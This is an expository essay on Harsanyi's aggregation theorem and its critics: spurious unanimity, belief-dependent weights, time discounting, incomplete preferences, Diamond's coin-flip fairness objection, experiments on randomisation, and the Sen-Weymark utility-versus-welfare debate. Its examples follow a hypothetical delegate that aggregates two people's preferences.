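| | Habitat | Relief | Change in Ana's utility | Change in Ben's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
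| Wet spring | +4 | −6 | +10 | −20 |
| Dry spring | −6 | +4 | −20 | +10 |

Ana is 80% sure that the spring will be wet, and Ben is 80% sure that it will be dry. Each expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so both want the deal. But they both want it only because they disagree about both the weather and the value of habitat. If they shared a forecast, at least one would refuse, because Ana needs the chance of a wet spring to be above 2/3 and Ben needs it to be below 1/3. If the group gives each person's utility a weight of 1, its total utility falls by 10 whatever the weather, because one person gains 10 and the other loses 20.

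Philippe Mongin named this "spurious unanimity". In Mongin and Pivato's example, each person gains 20 or loses 10 and is 60% sure of gaining. The two have different reasons for accepting, but both would still accept if they agreed that the chances were even. With the larger losses here, both people accept only because they disagree about the chances.

Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem fails when members differ in both their probabilities and their utility functions. If two such members rank at least one pair of options the same way, and they and their group each maximise expected utility with their own probabilities, the group cannot respect every ex ante agreement between the members.

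One solution is to ignore spurious agreements. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the group should follow its members' shared preferences only when the options depend on events to which all members give the same probabilities. The group's utility for outcomes is then again a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

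Mongin and Pivato show that this can still go wrong when people have private information. Suppose there are three possible states, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third state is impossible, and another learns that the first is. Both now give the middle state about a 4% chance, so both prefer a bet against it to a bet on it. But if they pooled their information, they would know that the middle state is certain.

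Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, restrict the Pareto condition further, to gambles on events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability, such as whether a digit far along in the decimal expansion of some unknown quantity is even. This restricted condition is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it leaves the group's probabilities open. They argue that choosing the weights is an ethical problem, separate from the evidential problem of choosing the probabilities. So a delegate could base its exchange rate on a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities and get its weather forecast from a meteorologist.

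### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The other option is to respect every ex ante agreement and give up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, and neither cares about the colour.

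If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet between them on the color.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove that no fixed weights lead to this policy in *Servant of Many Masters*. Suppose the weights add up to 1. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. If her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake, and if her weight is above 2/3, it gives her the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these choices tie. Even if the robot breaks the tie by colour, either Alice or Bob does worse than under the bet.

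The weights that do work change with what the robot sees. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the general rule that, under such a policy, each member's weight at any time is proportional to their initial weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the agent has observed so far.

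Every policy that is Pareto-optimal before the cake arrives maximises some fixed weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1, and Bob's probabilities are reversed. Once the robot sees red, only the terms for red matter, so Alice's utility is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If their initial weights were equal, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

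If the members share the same beliefs, the factors are always equal and the weights stay fixed, so Harsanyi's weighted sum is a special case. Mongin's impossibility result doesn't rule out the shifting weights, because it applies only when the group ranks outcomes the same way in every state. The robot's ranking depends on the state, since it prefers Alice to have the cake if the cake is red and Bob to have it if the cake is green.

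For Ana and Ben, this means that the weather can change the group's exchange rate for habitat. Suppose they start with equal weights, and the delegate trades after seeing whether the spring is wet or dry. After a wet spring, Ana's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, so the group's function is 3.4*h* + 1.6*r* and the exchange rate is about 2.1. After a dry spring, it is about 0.47. The rate is higher after a wet spring only because Ana won the bet, and neither of them thinks that a wet spring makes habitat more valuable.

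Whether a delegate should do this depends on what we think of spurious unanimity. Critch argues that the members must either accept the shifting weights or pass up a policy they would all prefer. But he assumes they already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own further, which is a demanding assumption for a real group. He also notes that members may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. And if the delegate has a better forecast than either member, it knows at least one of them is making a worse bet than they think. In that case it seems better for the delegate to share the forecast before the members agree on a policy than to settle the bet afterwards.

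### When members discount the future differently

The weights may also have to change if the members agree about all the facts but some are more patient than others. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so each day of delay reduces its value by a tenth. Adding up the two kinds of value gives the following totals.

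| Plan | Total value today |
| --- | --- |
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan today is to play now and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer every day, so the person plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The same thing can happen to a group if one member cares about play and another about work. Pitis proves that no rule with fixed weights can, for every combination of discount factors, make the group satisfy the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference and also rank tomorrow's choices today as it will rank them tomorrow.

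The remedy is to multiply each member's weight by that member's own discount factor after every period. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person starts work as planned.

This keeps the group to its plan, but the most patient member gradually gains almost all the influence. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and they start with equal weights. The group's exchange rate for habitat starts at 1, rises to about 1.4 after one period and reaches about 3.96 after ten, which is almost Ana's own rate of 4. Ben accepts this at the start because he cares so little about what happens ten periods later. When the tenth period comes, he may care about it as much as Ana does, but the plan he accepted leaves him with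 almost no influence.

Pitis regards this as a serious problem because it lets the preferences of the first period govern all later periods. As a compromise, he suggests letting old commitments gradually lose influence. After each period, the group mixes the weights carried over from the past with a fresh set that reflects its members' current preferences. The group then won't always stick to its original plan, but the plan can still guide its choices for a long time.

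### Members who can't rank every option

The theorem also assumes that every member can rank any two lotteries. Ana may be unable to rank some pairs, or she may have a complete ranking that the delegate knows only in part. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) covers both cases by giving each member a set of utility functions. A member finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

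Suppose Ana's exchange rate for habitat is somewhere between 2 and 4. Her set then contains every function *ah* + *r* with *a* between 2 and 4. She would give up 1 unit of relief for a unit of habitat and would refuse to give up 5, but she can't decide whether to give up 3. Ben's only function is still *h* + 4*r*.

The group can have a set of functions too. Danan and colleagues prove that if the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do, then every function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with weights of zero or more. The result requires a technical condition on the sets, which holds here. Under Pareto indifference alone, the sum may need two functions from each member's set, one with a weight of zero or more and one with a weight of zero or less.

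With weights of 1 and 1, the group's functions have the form (*a* + 1)*h* + 5*r*, so its exchange rate ranges from 0.6 to 1. The group could instead use only *a* = 4, which fixes its rate at 1 and lets it rank every option, even though Ana can't.

This freedom looks less attractive if Ben is as undecided as Ana. Suppose both have rates between 2 and 4. The group could still settle on a rate of 3 and buy habitat at 2.9, although neither member can say whether that is a good deal. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose that if no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. At a price of 2.9, neither Ana nor Ben finds buying at least as good as not buying, or the reverse, so under this principle the group has to reserve judgment too.

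Kurata and Nakamura prove that under their principle, for every combination of one function from each member, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions, provided that there are two outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way. Danan and colleagues' condition requires the converse, that every function in the group's set be a weighted sum of some such combination. If a group satisfies both conditions and all its members have the same set, the group must have that set too.

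The new principle doesn't always leave the group undecided, because the weights can differ from one combination to the next. Suppose again that only Ana is unsure, and that the group's only function is *h* + *r*. If *a* = 4, weights of 1 and 1 give 5*h* + 5*r*, and if *a* = 2, weights of 3 and 1 give 7*h* + 7*r*. Both rank every lottery as *h* + *r* does, and suitable weights exist for every value in between. So the delegate can trade at a rate of 1 and satisfy both conditions without learning Ana's rate.

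## Expected utility for the group, and Diamond's objection

The Pareto condition constrains a group only where its members agree. Harsanyi also assumed that the group itself ranks lotteries by expected utility and so satisfies the independence axiom. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a group concerned with fairness should violate this axiom.

### One project and a coin flip

Suppose Ana and Ben's community can afford only one project, either a wetland (1 unit of habitat) or an animal sanctuary (1 unit of relief), and half a project is useless. Under the original formulas, Ana's utility is 4 with the wetland and 1 with the sanctuary, and Ben's is 1 with the wetland and 4 with the sanctuary. To simplify the numbers, we subtract 1 from each utility function and then divide by 3, which doesn't change anyone's preferences.

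| Option | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wetland | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctuary | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip between the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Diamond's own example, which has the same structure, a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people. If the group counts Ana and Ben equally, it is indifferent between the wetland and the sanctuary. The independence axiom then rules out a preference for the coin flip, just as it did for the group that takes the lower of its members' expected utilities. Mixing each option half and half with the wetland turns the sanctuary into the coin flip and leaves the wetland unchanged, so the flip must be exactly as good as the wetland.

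The Pareto condition doesn't apply here, because Ben prefers the flip to the wetland and Ana doesn't. Making the group averse to unequal outcomes wouldn't help. Both sides of the coin lead to equally unequal outcomes, so the flip's average value is no higher than the value of either outcome.

Many people would still rather flip the coin, because it gives both Ana and Ben a chance. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the fair way to choose the victims was by lot, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality and oppression.

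Only the point about equal footing is a problem for the independence axiom. If Ana suspects that the delegate favours Ben, a coin flip prevents a bad consequence, which a group that maximises expected utility can count like any other. The flip counts against the axiom only if it is still better when everyone knows that the delegate is impartial.

### A name that nobody can read

Fleurbaey argues that it isn't. The group could replace the coin with a device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ana's, using the device is the same as building the wetland. If the name is Ben's, it is the same as building the sanctuary, which an impartial group finds equally good. If the name is illegible, that shouldn't matter, because the group would have been indifferent whichever name it read. A coin is much like this device, since the way someone tosses it already determines how it will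 land.

He also suspects that people fill in details that the example leaves out. If Ana got the project through connections, a coin flip would clearly have been fairer. If an earlier coin flip picked her, it's much less obvious that the group should flip another one.

The illegible name helps show what someone values about the flip. If fairness depends only on who ends up with what, it is hard to see how smudging the name could improve anything. But a defender of Diamond can say that Ben is owed a chance, and that his chances depend on what people know when they choose. Ben has a chance in this sense when nobody can read Ana's name, but not when everyone can. A drawback of this reply is that someone who knew more than the group would see no reason to flip.

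Fleurbaey doesn't think the concern for chances is a pure illusion, though. Following a suggestion by the economists Deschamps and Gevers, he notes that hope can make part of a person's life go better even if it turns out to be false. On this view a late flip is better than an early one, because the eventual loser can hope for longer.

### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

If hope or fair treatment matters to people, we could include it in the description of the outcome. The philosopher John Broome proposed measuring individual utilities so that they reflect fairness. Losing a fair coin flip is then a different outcome for Ben from losing because the delegate decided without one.

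Suppose the loser's utility is 0 after a fair flip and −0.2 after a decision without one. Building the wetland outright gives a total of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the flip gives 1 whichever way it lands. The group now prefers the flip and still maximises a sum of utilities. The argument from independence no longer applies, because mixing two outright decisions doesn't produce the outcomes of a fair flip.

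This may make the axiom empty. Fleurbaey notes that we can keep independence by enriching the outcomes, but the axiom then constrains choices very little. People who violate it in Allais's example could say that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing. If every difference between two lotteries may count as a difference between their outcomes, no choice can violate the axiom, so it can't guide a group's choices.

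Suppose that neither Ana nor Ben cares how the delegate picked the project. They are then both indifferent between a wetland that followed a coin flip and one that didn't, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. Any bonus for fairness therefore has to come from what Ana and Ben themselves care about, and the delegate can't add one on its own initiative.

Even then, it may be hard to measure. On the numbers above, Ben should find losing a fair flip as good as a gamble with a 1/6 chance of winning and a 5/6 chance of losing without having had a chance. But someone who faces that gamble does have a chance, so it's unclear what the gamble could be. The theorem assumes that the group and its members can rank lotteries over all the outcomes, which is harder to make sense of when an outcome's description includes the lottery that led to it. Broome's proposal is still a sensible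 way to treat members who care about procedure, but it makes the theorem harder to apply.

### Replacing the independence axiom

Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes alone and weaken the axiom. In their theory the members still maximise expected utility, and the group still satisfies continuity and strong Pareto. Two new conditions replace independence for the group:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which of them gets which probability in a mixture. A 1/3 chance of the wetland and a 2/3 chance of the sanctuary is as good as the reverse.
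- Randomisation preference: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, but some member prefers one of them and another member prefers the other, the group strictly prefers a half-and-half mixture to either.

Epstein and Segal prove that a group satisfies all these conditions if and only if it can rank lotteries by a certain kind of quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. A quadratic function can contain squares of the utilities and products of two of them, but no higher powers. The function must increase whenever a member's expected utility does, and it must be strictly quasi-concave, which means that the midpoint between two equally good combinations of expected utilities is better than either.

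One direction of the proof, from a quadratic function to mixture symmetry, can be shown on a graph. As the probability of the wetland rises from 0 to 1, Ana's and Ben's expected utilities change at a constant rate, so the graph of a quadratic function of them is a parabola (or a straight line). If the wetland and the sanctuary are equally good, the curve is equally high at both ends, so it is symmetric around the middle, which gives mixture symmetry. Strict quasi-concavity makes the curve higher in the middle than at the ends, so the best probability is exactly one half.

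A simple example is *W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂, where *u*₁ is Ana's expected utility and *u*₂ is Ben's.

| Chance of the wetland | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *W* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.1875 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.1875 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A sure award is worth 1 and the fair flip is worth 1.25. The group would flip even if one project were slightly better. If the sanctuary gave Ben only 0.9, the flip would be worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.225 = 1.175, still more than the 1 from a sure award to the wetland.

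A critic could ask why mixture symmetry should apply only to two lotteries. A natural extension to three equally good lotteries would let the group swap the probabilities of any two and leave the third alone. But if the third lottery is the same as the second, this extension implies that all mixtures of the wetland and the sanctuary are equally good, so the coin flip has no value. Epstein and Segal reply that the third lottery destroys the symmetry between the other two. This seems right, because if the sanctuary appears twice, swapping the wetland's probability with one of the sanctuary's two probabilities changes Ana's overall chance of getting what she wants.

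Unlike a sum, *W* also requires Ana's and Ben's utilities to have comparable zero points. If we add 9 to all of Ben's utilities, *W* becomes 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 for the wetland and 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 for the sanctuary, although nobody's preferences have changed. The group can avoid this by adjusting its formula to offset the added 9, but it then needs another reason to think the formula treats Ana and Ben equally.

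*W* also can't account for every concern about equality. Fleurbaey discusses a coin flip that gives either both people a prize or neither of them. Each person's expected utility is 0.5, as in Diamond's flip, so *W* is 1.25 for both flips. But many people would prefer the flip in which neither person ends up worse off than the other. Fleurbaey mentions a proposal by Ben Porath and colleagues to combine an ex ante criterion with an ex post one, which can rank this flip above Diamond's, and Diamond's above a sure award to one person.

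### What happens to the exchange rate

In a weighted sum, a member's weight is the amount by which the group's utility rises when that member's utility rises by one unit. For a small increase under *W*, this amount is 1 + *u*₂ for Ana and 1 + *u*₁ for Ben. Each person's effective weight therefore increases as the other's prospects improve.

A unit of habitat adds 4/3 to Ana's utility and 1/3 to Ben's, and a unit of relief does the reverse. The group's exchange rate for habitat is therefore

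[4(1 + *u*₂) + (1 + *u*₁)] / [(1 + *u*₂) + 4(1 + *u*₁)].

| What the community has | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Exchange rate for habitat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wetland | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A coin flip that hasn't landed yet | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The sanctuary | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose outsiders now offer the group a little more habitat in exchange for 0.8 units of relief per unit of habitat. The group accepts if it has the sanctuary or is waiting for the coin to land, but refuses if it already has the wetland. Ana's rate is 4 and Ben's is 1/4 in all three cases, and an equally weighted sum of their utilities would give the group a rate of 1 in each.

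The group's rate still lies between Ana's and Ben's, because both weights are positive. But the delegate can no longer work it out once and apply it to every deal. Some bargaining rules move the weights in a similar way. The delegate has this problem even without ever flipping a coin, because the rates for the wetland and the sanctuary are rates for sure outcomes. Epstein and Segal similarly point out that their theorem's case for a quadratic function also covers groups that can divide everything they have and so never need a lottery.

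### Why not flip again?

Suppose the coin lands heads, so the community gets the wetland. If the group now applies *W* afresh, the wetland is worth 1 and another flip is worth 1.25. So the group flips again, and for the same reason keeps flipping and never builds anything.

The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of problem to defend expected utility for groups. He argued that a group should carry out its plans and that its choices should depend only on what is still possible. A group that strictly prefers the flip can't satisfy both requirements.

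Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the idea that only the future matters. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell his story about a mother with two children and one treat. She flips a coin, and the child who loses points out that, by her own preferences, she should flip again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance." She is consistent over time because she takes into account the risks the children have already faced.

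Epstein and Segal's theory gives the group a precise way to do the same. After heads, the group should assign each option the value it would have given, before the flip, to a plan to take that option on heads and build the sanctuary on tails. For the wetland, this plan is the original flip, worth 1.25. For a second flip, the plan gives a 1/4 chance of the wetland and a 3/4 chance of the sanctuary, which is worth 1.1875, so the group builds the wetland.

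If we write out this new ranking, drop the constant and multiply by 4, we get 3*u*₁ + 2*u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂. Ana's utility now has a larger coefficient than Ben's, because the outcome that didn't happen would have favoured him.

Failing to update can lower everyone's expected utility. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group tries to maximise the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each expects (12 + 2)/2 = 7. But if the group multiplies the utilities again after the flip, it prefers to give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Under this policy, each person's expected utility before the flip is only (10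 + 3)/2 = 6.5.

Updating keeps the group to its plan but makes the group's exchange rate depend on the past. If Ana and Ben's community got the wetland through a flip, the updated function gives each of them an effective weight of 3, so the exchange rate stays at 1. If the community built the wetland without a flip, the rate is 0.67, even though the members, the habitat and the relief are the same in both cases. A delegate would therefore need a record of past lotteries to know what habitat is worth to the group today.

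It seems reasonable for Ben's lost chance to count when he asks for a second flip. It's harder to see why it should still affect how much the group values habitat years later, but under the theory, the group can't accept the first effect without the second.

### Lotteries that nature has already held

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975. He didn't think lotteries made anything fairer, and he argued that even if they did, we wouldn't need to hold any, because accidents of birth and personal history already make our lives random enough. In a passage that Epstein and Segal quote, he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature." If randomising were good in itself, a government that could reallocate people's genes at random would have a reason to do so.

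Epstein and Segal answer this the same way they answer the demand for a second flip. Before birth, they argue, everyone has an equal claim to good genes, and nature's lottery gives everyone a chance. After that lottery, the claims are no longer equal, so a second lottery would make things worse.

They also turn the objection against Harsanyi. Suppose that organ transplants were free and safe, and that whenever someone's organ failed, the government could pick a person at random and force the two to swap. A group that adds up utilities would be indifferent between this policy and leaving the organs where they are. Sen had made the same point about reallocating genes. Harsanyi's view implies that nothing is wrong with these policies, so his examples are at least as awkward for his view as for Diamond's.

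But this reply works only if the group starts counting early enough. Epstein and Segal say that their theory doesn't determine the starting time or the members' weights at that time. Suppose the group starts after one person's organ has failed, when the healthy person's utility is 1 and the sick person's is 0. Under *W*, leaving things as they are is worth 1 and a forced lottery for the healthy organ is worth 1.25, so the group again prefers the odd policy.

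Starting early causes a different problem. Epstein and Segal consider a society that must send one of two people to war, one with green eyes and one with blue. If the rule is always to draft the green-eyed person, then viewed from before birth the draft is already a fair lottery, because chance determines eye colour. Few people who want a draft lottery would accept this rule as a substitute.

The theory therefore doesn't fully meet Harsanyi's challenge, because it gives sensible results only if we choose a suitable starting time for each case. A delegate can avoid this problem more easily than a government can, because the group's members can agree on a date from which past chances count, such as the day they appoint the delegate.

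### What people do with coins and tickets

Diamond appealed to a judgement that he expected others to share. Experiments can test how common it is, but not whether it is correct. Many people also violate independence when they choose between Allais's tickets, and a defender of the axiom can say that both violations are mistakes. Experiments can also rule out some less interesting explanations, such as that people flip coins because they don't care which option they get.

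Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, tested this in Munich. Each decision-maker could take €7.50 and leave another participant with nothing, give both of them €5, or let a computer choose between the two at random. 44% took the €7.50, 28% chose the equal split, and 28% randomised. When randomising cost both people €0.10, 21% still chose it, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. When the choice was between keeping €1 and giving it to the German Red Cross, which knew nothing about the experiment, 25% randomised. This suggests that they weren't just trying to look good to the recipient.

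The pattern nearly disappeared for a private good, with only 6% randomising between €7.50 and a package of €5, a coffee mug and some tea. The people who randomised also didn't seem to be generally bad at following expected utility theory. In the main experiment, 35% of decision-makers violated it in hypothetical Allais choices, but only one of them chose to randomise.

These decision-makers were dividing money between themselves and someone else, whereas Diamond's government has no stake of its own. Sandroni and colleagues came closer to his example when they asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy. About 95% chose a coin toss. Another 101 people answered a version in which the candy was one child's favourite kind but not the other's, and 67% still chose the toss. An expected utility maximiser who thinks it better to give the candy to the child who likes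 it more wouldn't choose the toss, but a group that uses *W* might. Both questions were hypothetical, though, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing the fair option.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, tested whether people care about chances or final outcomes. They gave 76 students 100 tokens each to divide with a stranger. In the ordinary version, the tokens were worth $10 in total, and the students gave away 21 on average. In another version, each token was a 1% chance of winning a $10 prize that only one of the two could get. Someone who cares only about final outcomes, and would rather win than lose, should give nothing, because one person will end up with everything either way. But 43% of students gave some tokens, and the average was 18.

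Concern for expected payoffs alone doesn't explain the results either. When the students kept their own share as sure money but their gifts bought the stranger only a chance of a prize, they gave about 15.5 tokens, although the expected payoffs were the same as in the ordinary version. Brock and colleagues conclude that people probably care about both chances and outcomes. If utility is proportional to money, *W* doesn't fit this behaviour, because it depends only on expected utilities.

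Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people stick to a fair division of chances. Their 702 participants allocated lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. In each round a computer had already allocated ten tickets, often very unequally, and the participant allocated ten more. If the computer had given all ten to one family, for example, the participant could equalise the families' chances by giving ten to the other.

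In some rounds, the researchers later told participants that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had allocated, and unexpectedly let them change the allocation. In 44.3% of these cases, the participant had first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to giving each family five tickets. In only 17.2%, the participant equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation, as Machina's mother would. The switch looks fair at the time, but it makes the families' overall chances unequal. In the example, the family that started with all the computer's tickets has a 50% chance of winning with those and a 25% chance of winning with the new ones, so its overall chance is 75%.

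One explanation is that people can't help changing their minds and would welcome a way to stop themselves. Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants decide in advance whether they wanted the opportunity to revise. They chose to give it up 40.6% of the time, chose to keep it 30.2% of the time, and said they didn't care 29.2% of the time. But participants who had consistently switched in earlier rounds gave it up only 17% of the time, while those who had never switched gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering twice.

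Another 46 participants had to say in advance what should happen if the winning ticket was one of theirs. Of these plans, 57% split the tickets evenly and only 16% kept the families' overall chances equal. So most people who switch seem to do it on purpose. Andreoni and colleagues think these people follow a simple rule of treating the two families equally in whatever choice is in front of them.

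This makes the popularity of coin flips weaker evidence for Diamond's view. Many people who want to equalise chances don't want the policy that does so. Andreoni and colleagues also state that they studied which standards people use, not which are right.

The results do matter to a delegate whose members ask it to be fair. Ben may in good faith both agree to a coin flip and ask for another when he loses, so the delegate should decide beforehand whether the first result is final. If it gives him a second flip whenever he loses the first, his chance of getting the sanctuary is 75%.

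## Utility and welfare: the objection of Sen and Weymark

If a group gives up on coin flips, ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects every agreement among its members, then by Harsanyi's theorem it maximises a weighted sum of their vNM utilities. Harsanyi took this to be utilitarianism. But utilitarians add up welfare, which is how well people's lives are going, and a vNM function only represents a person's preferences over gambles. Sen and Weymark argued that Harsanyi hadn't shown that welfare and vNM utility are the same. *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal 2015) reports that Broome calls this the "standard objection" to Harsanyi.

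Sen and Weymark's objection rests on grounds that Mongin and Pivato describe as technical and tied to vNM theory, not on a claim that utilitarianism is a bad moral theory. Someone can accept the theorem and all its premises and still ask what the sum of utilities means.

### Two objections

If Ana's utility is 0 in the worst outcome, 100 in the best and 60 in a middle one, then she finds the middle outcome exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. It doesn't follow that the middle outcome takes her 60% of the way from the worst life to the best. It might take her only a third of the way, and have a utility of 60 because she dislikes taking chances.

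Sen agreed that vNM numbers are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but he objected that this is no reason to use them whenever we talk about welfare. In a 1986 passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, he complains that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare. Classical utilitarians had such a concept, or thought they did, so Harsanyi's result is a much weaker claim than theirs.

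Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, put more stress on the addition itself. To simplify the notation, let each member's vNM function already include that member's weight, so that *g* = *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ. We can relabel each member's expected utilities with any increasing function φᵢ, which gives *v*ᵢ = φᵢ(*u*ᵢ), and relabel the group's with another, which gives *v* = φ(*g*). Higher numbers still go to better lotteries, so the new functions represent the same preferences. But the formula that connects them is now

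*v* = φ(φ₁⁻¹(*v*₁) + … + φₙ⁻¹(*v*ₙ)).

First, φᵢ⁻¹ turns each member's new number back into the old one. We then add the old numbers, and φ turns the total into the group's new number. Suppose every φ replaces a number *x* with 2 to the power *x*. If a lottery has an expected utility of 3 for Ana and 1 for Ben, their new numbers are 8 and 2, and the group's is 2⁴ = 16. That is 8 × 2, so the group's number is now the product of its members' numbers instead of their sum.

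(Squaring Ana's utilities did change her predicted choices earlier, because we squared the value of each outcome and then took the average. Here the relabelling comes after the averaging, so it can't change how any two lotteries compare.)

Weymark concludes that whether the group's formula is a sum has no significance, because it is a sum only if we use vNM functions throughout, and "the use of such representations is arbitrary." d'Aspremont and Mongin point out that we can recover people's attitudes to risk from any relabelled function by undoing the relabelling, which counters the possible defence that only vNM functions capture those attitudes. They count the decision to consider only vNM functions as one of three assumptions that give the theorem its ethical content.

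Weymark's relabelling doesn't change any choices. The group that multiplies 8 by 2 picks the same lotteries as the group that adds 3 and 1. He objects to the claim that the group is adding up something real. Sen's objection raises a more practical worry, because if utility isn't welfare, a group that adds utilities may choose differently from one that adds welfare.

### When caution decides a choice without risk

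Suppose that Ana and Ben's community can restore a marsh or plant hedgerows, and that Ana and Ben each have a score from 0 to 100 for how well off they would be under each project. Assume for now that the scores are comparable between people and that the group weights them equally.

| Project | Ana's score | Ben's score | Total score | Ana's utility if she is cautious | Sum of utilities if she is cautious |
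| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marsh | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedgerows | 36 | 50 | 86 | 60 | 110 |

If Ana's and Ben's vNM utilities equal their scores, the marsh wins by 100 to 86. Now let Ana's utility be ten times the square root of her score, while Ben's stays the same. She ranks all sure outcomes as before, and her utility still runs from 0 to 100. Only her attitude to gambles is different. A coin flip between scores of 0 and 100 used to be as good to her as a sure 50, and now it's only as good as a sure 25. With this change, the hedgerows win by 110 to 100. Ana's caution about gambles has made the project she prefers lose, even though neither project involves any risk.

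Giving Ana a weight above 1.25 would make the marsh win, but it wouldn't correct for her caution in every choice. Suppose the community also has to choose between a pond, which gives Ana a score of 36 and Ben 0, and an animal clinic, which gives Ana 0 and Ben 50. The clinic has the higher total score, but with a weight of 1.25, Ana's weighted utility from the pond is 75, so the pond wins. The clinic wins only if her weight is below 5/6. No single weight makes both choices agree with the total scores, because Ana's caution raises the value of her gains when she has little and lowers it when she has a lot.

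We can derive this result from Harsanyi's premises without adding utilities. Suppose a shelter would give Ana 0 and Ben 100, and the group considers it exactly as good as the marsh. Building both would give each of them 100. Now consider a lottery with a 50% chance of the marsh, a 40% chance of the shelter and a 10% chance of both.

- Ana has a 60% chance of 100 in this lottery and otherwise gets 0. Since she is cautious, that's as good for her as a sure 36, which is what the hedgerows give her.
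- Ben has a 50% chance of 100, which is as good for him as a sure 50, and the hedgerows give him 50.
- So both are indifferent between the hedgerows and the lottery, and by Pareto indifference the group is too.
- The lottery gives the group a 90% chance of something as good as the marsh and a 10% chance of something better. By independence, it is better than the marsh.

The hedgerows are therefore better than the marsh. If Ana weren't cautious, a sure 36 would be worth only a 36% chance of 100 to her, and the same kind of argument would favour the marsh.

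Someone who thinks that the group should go by total scores therefore has to reject one of the premises, not just the word "utilitarianism". They could say that the group may prefer the lottery to the hedgerows even though neither member does, or that the group needn't satisfy independence.

### Harsanyi's answer, and the appeal to measurement

Harsanyi made a similar point in reply to Sen. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he said that Sen would have us always choose the policy that maximises a particular weighted sum of vNM utilities, but refuse to call those utilities welfare. He couldn't see what we would gain from this "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation."

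That is a fair answer to someone who accepts the premises and wants to know what the group should do, but it doesn't answer Sen, who asked why the sum should count as a sum of welfare. Sen imagined a conversation in which a character like Harsanyi asks where these other welfare numbers come from, if not from choices. The other character replies that they come from introspection, as do Harsanyi's own comparisons between people.

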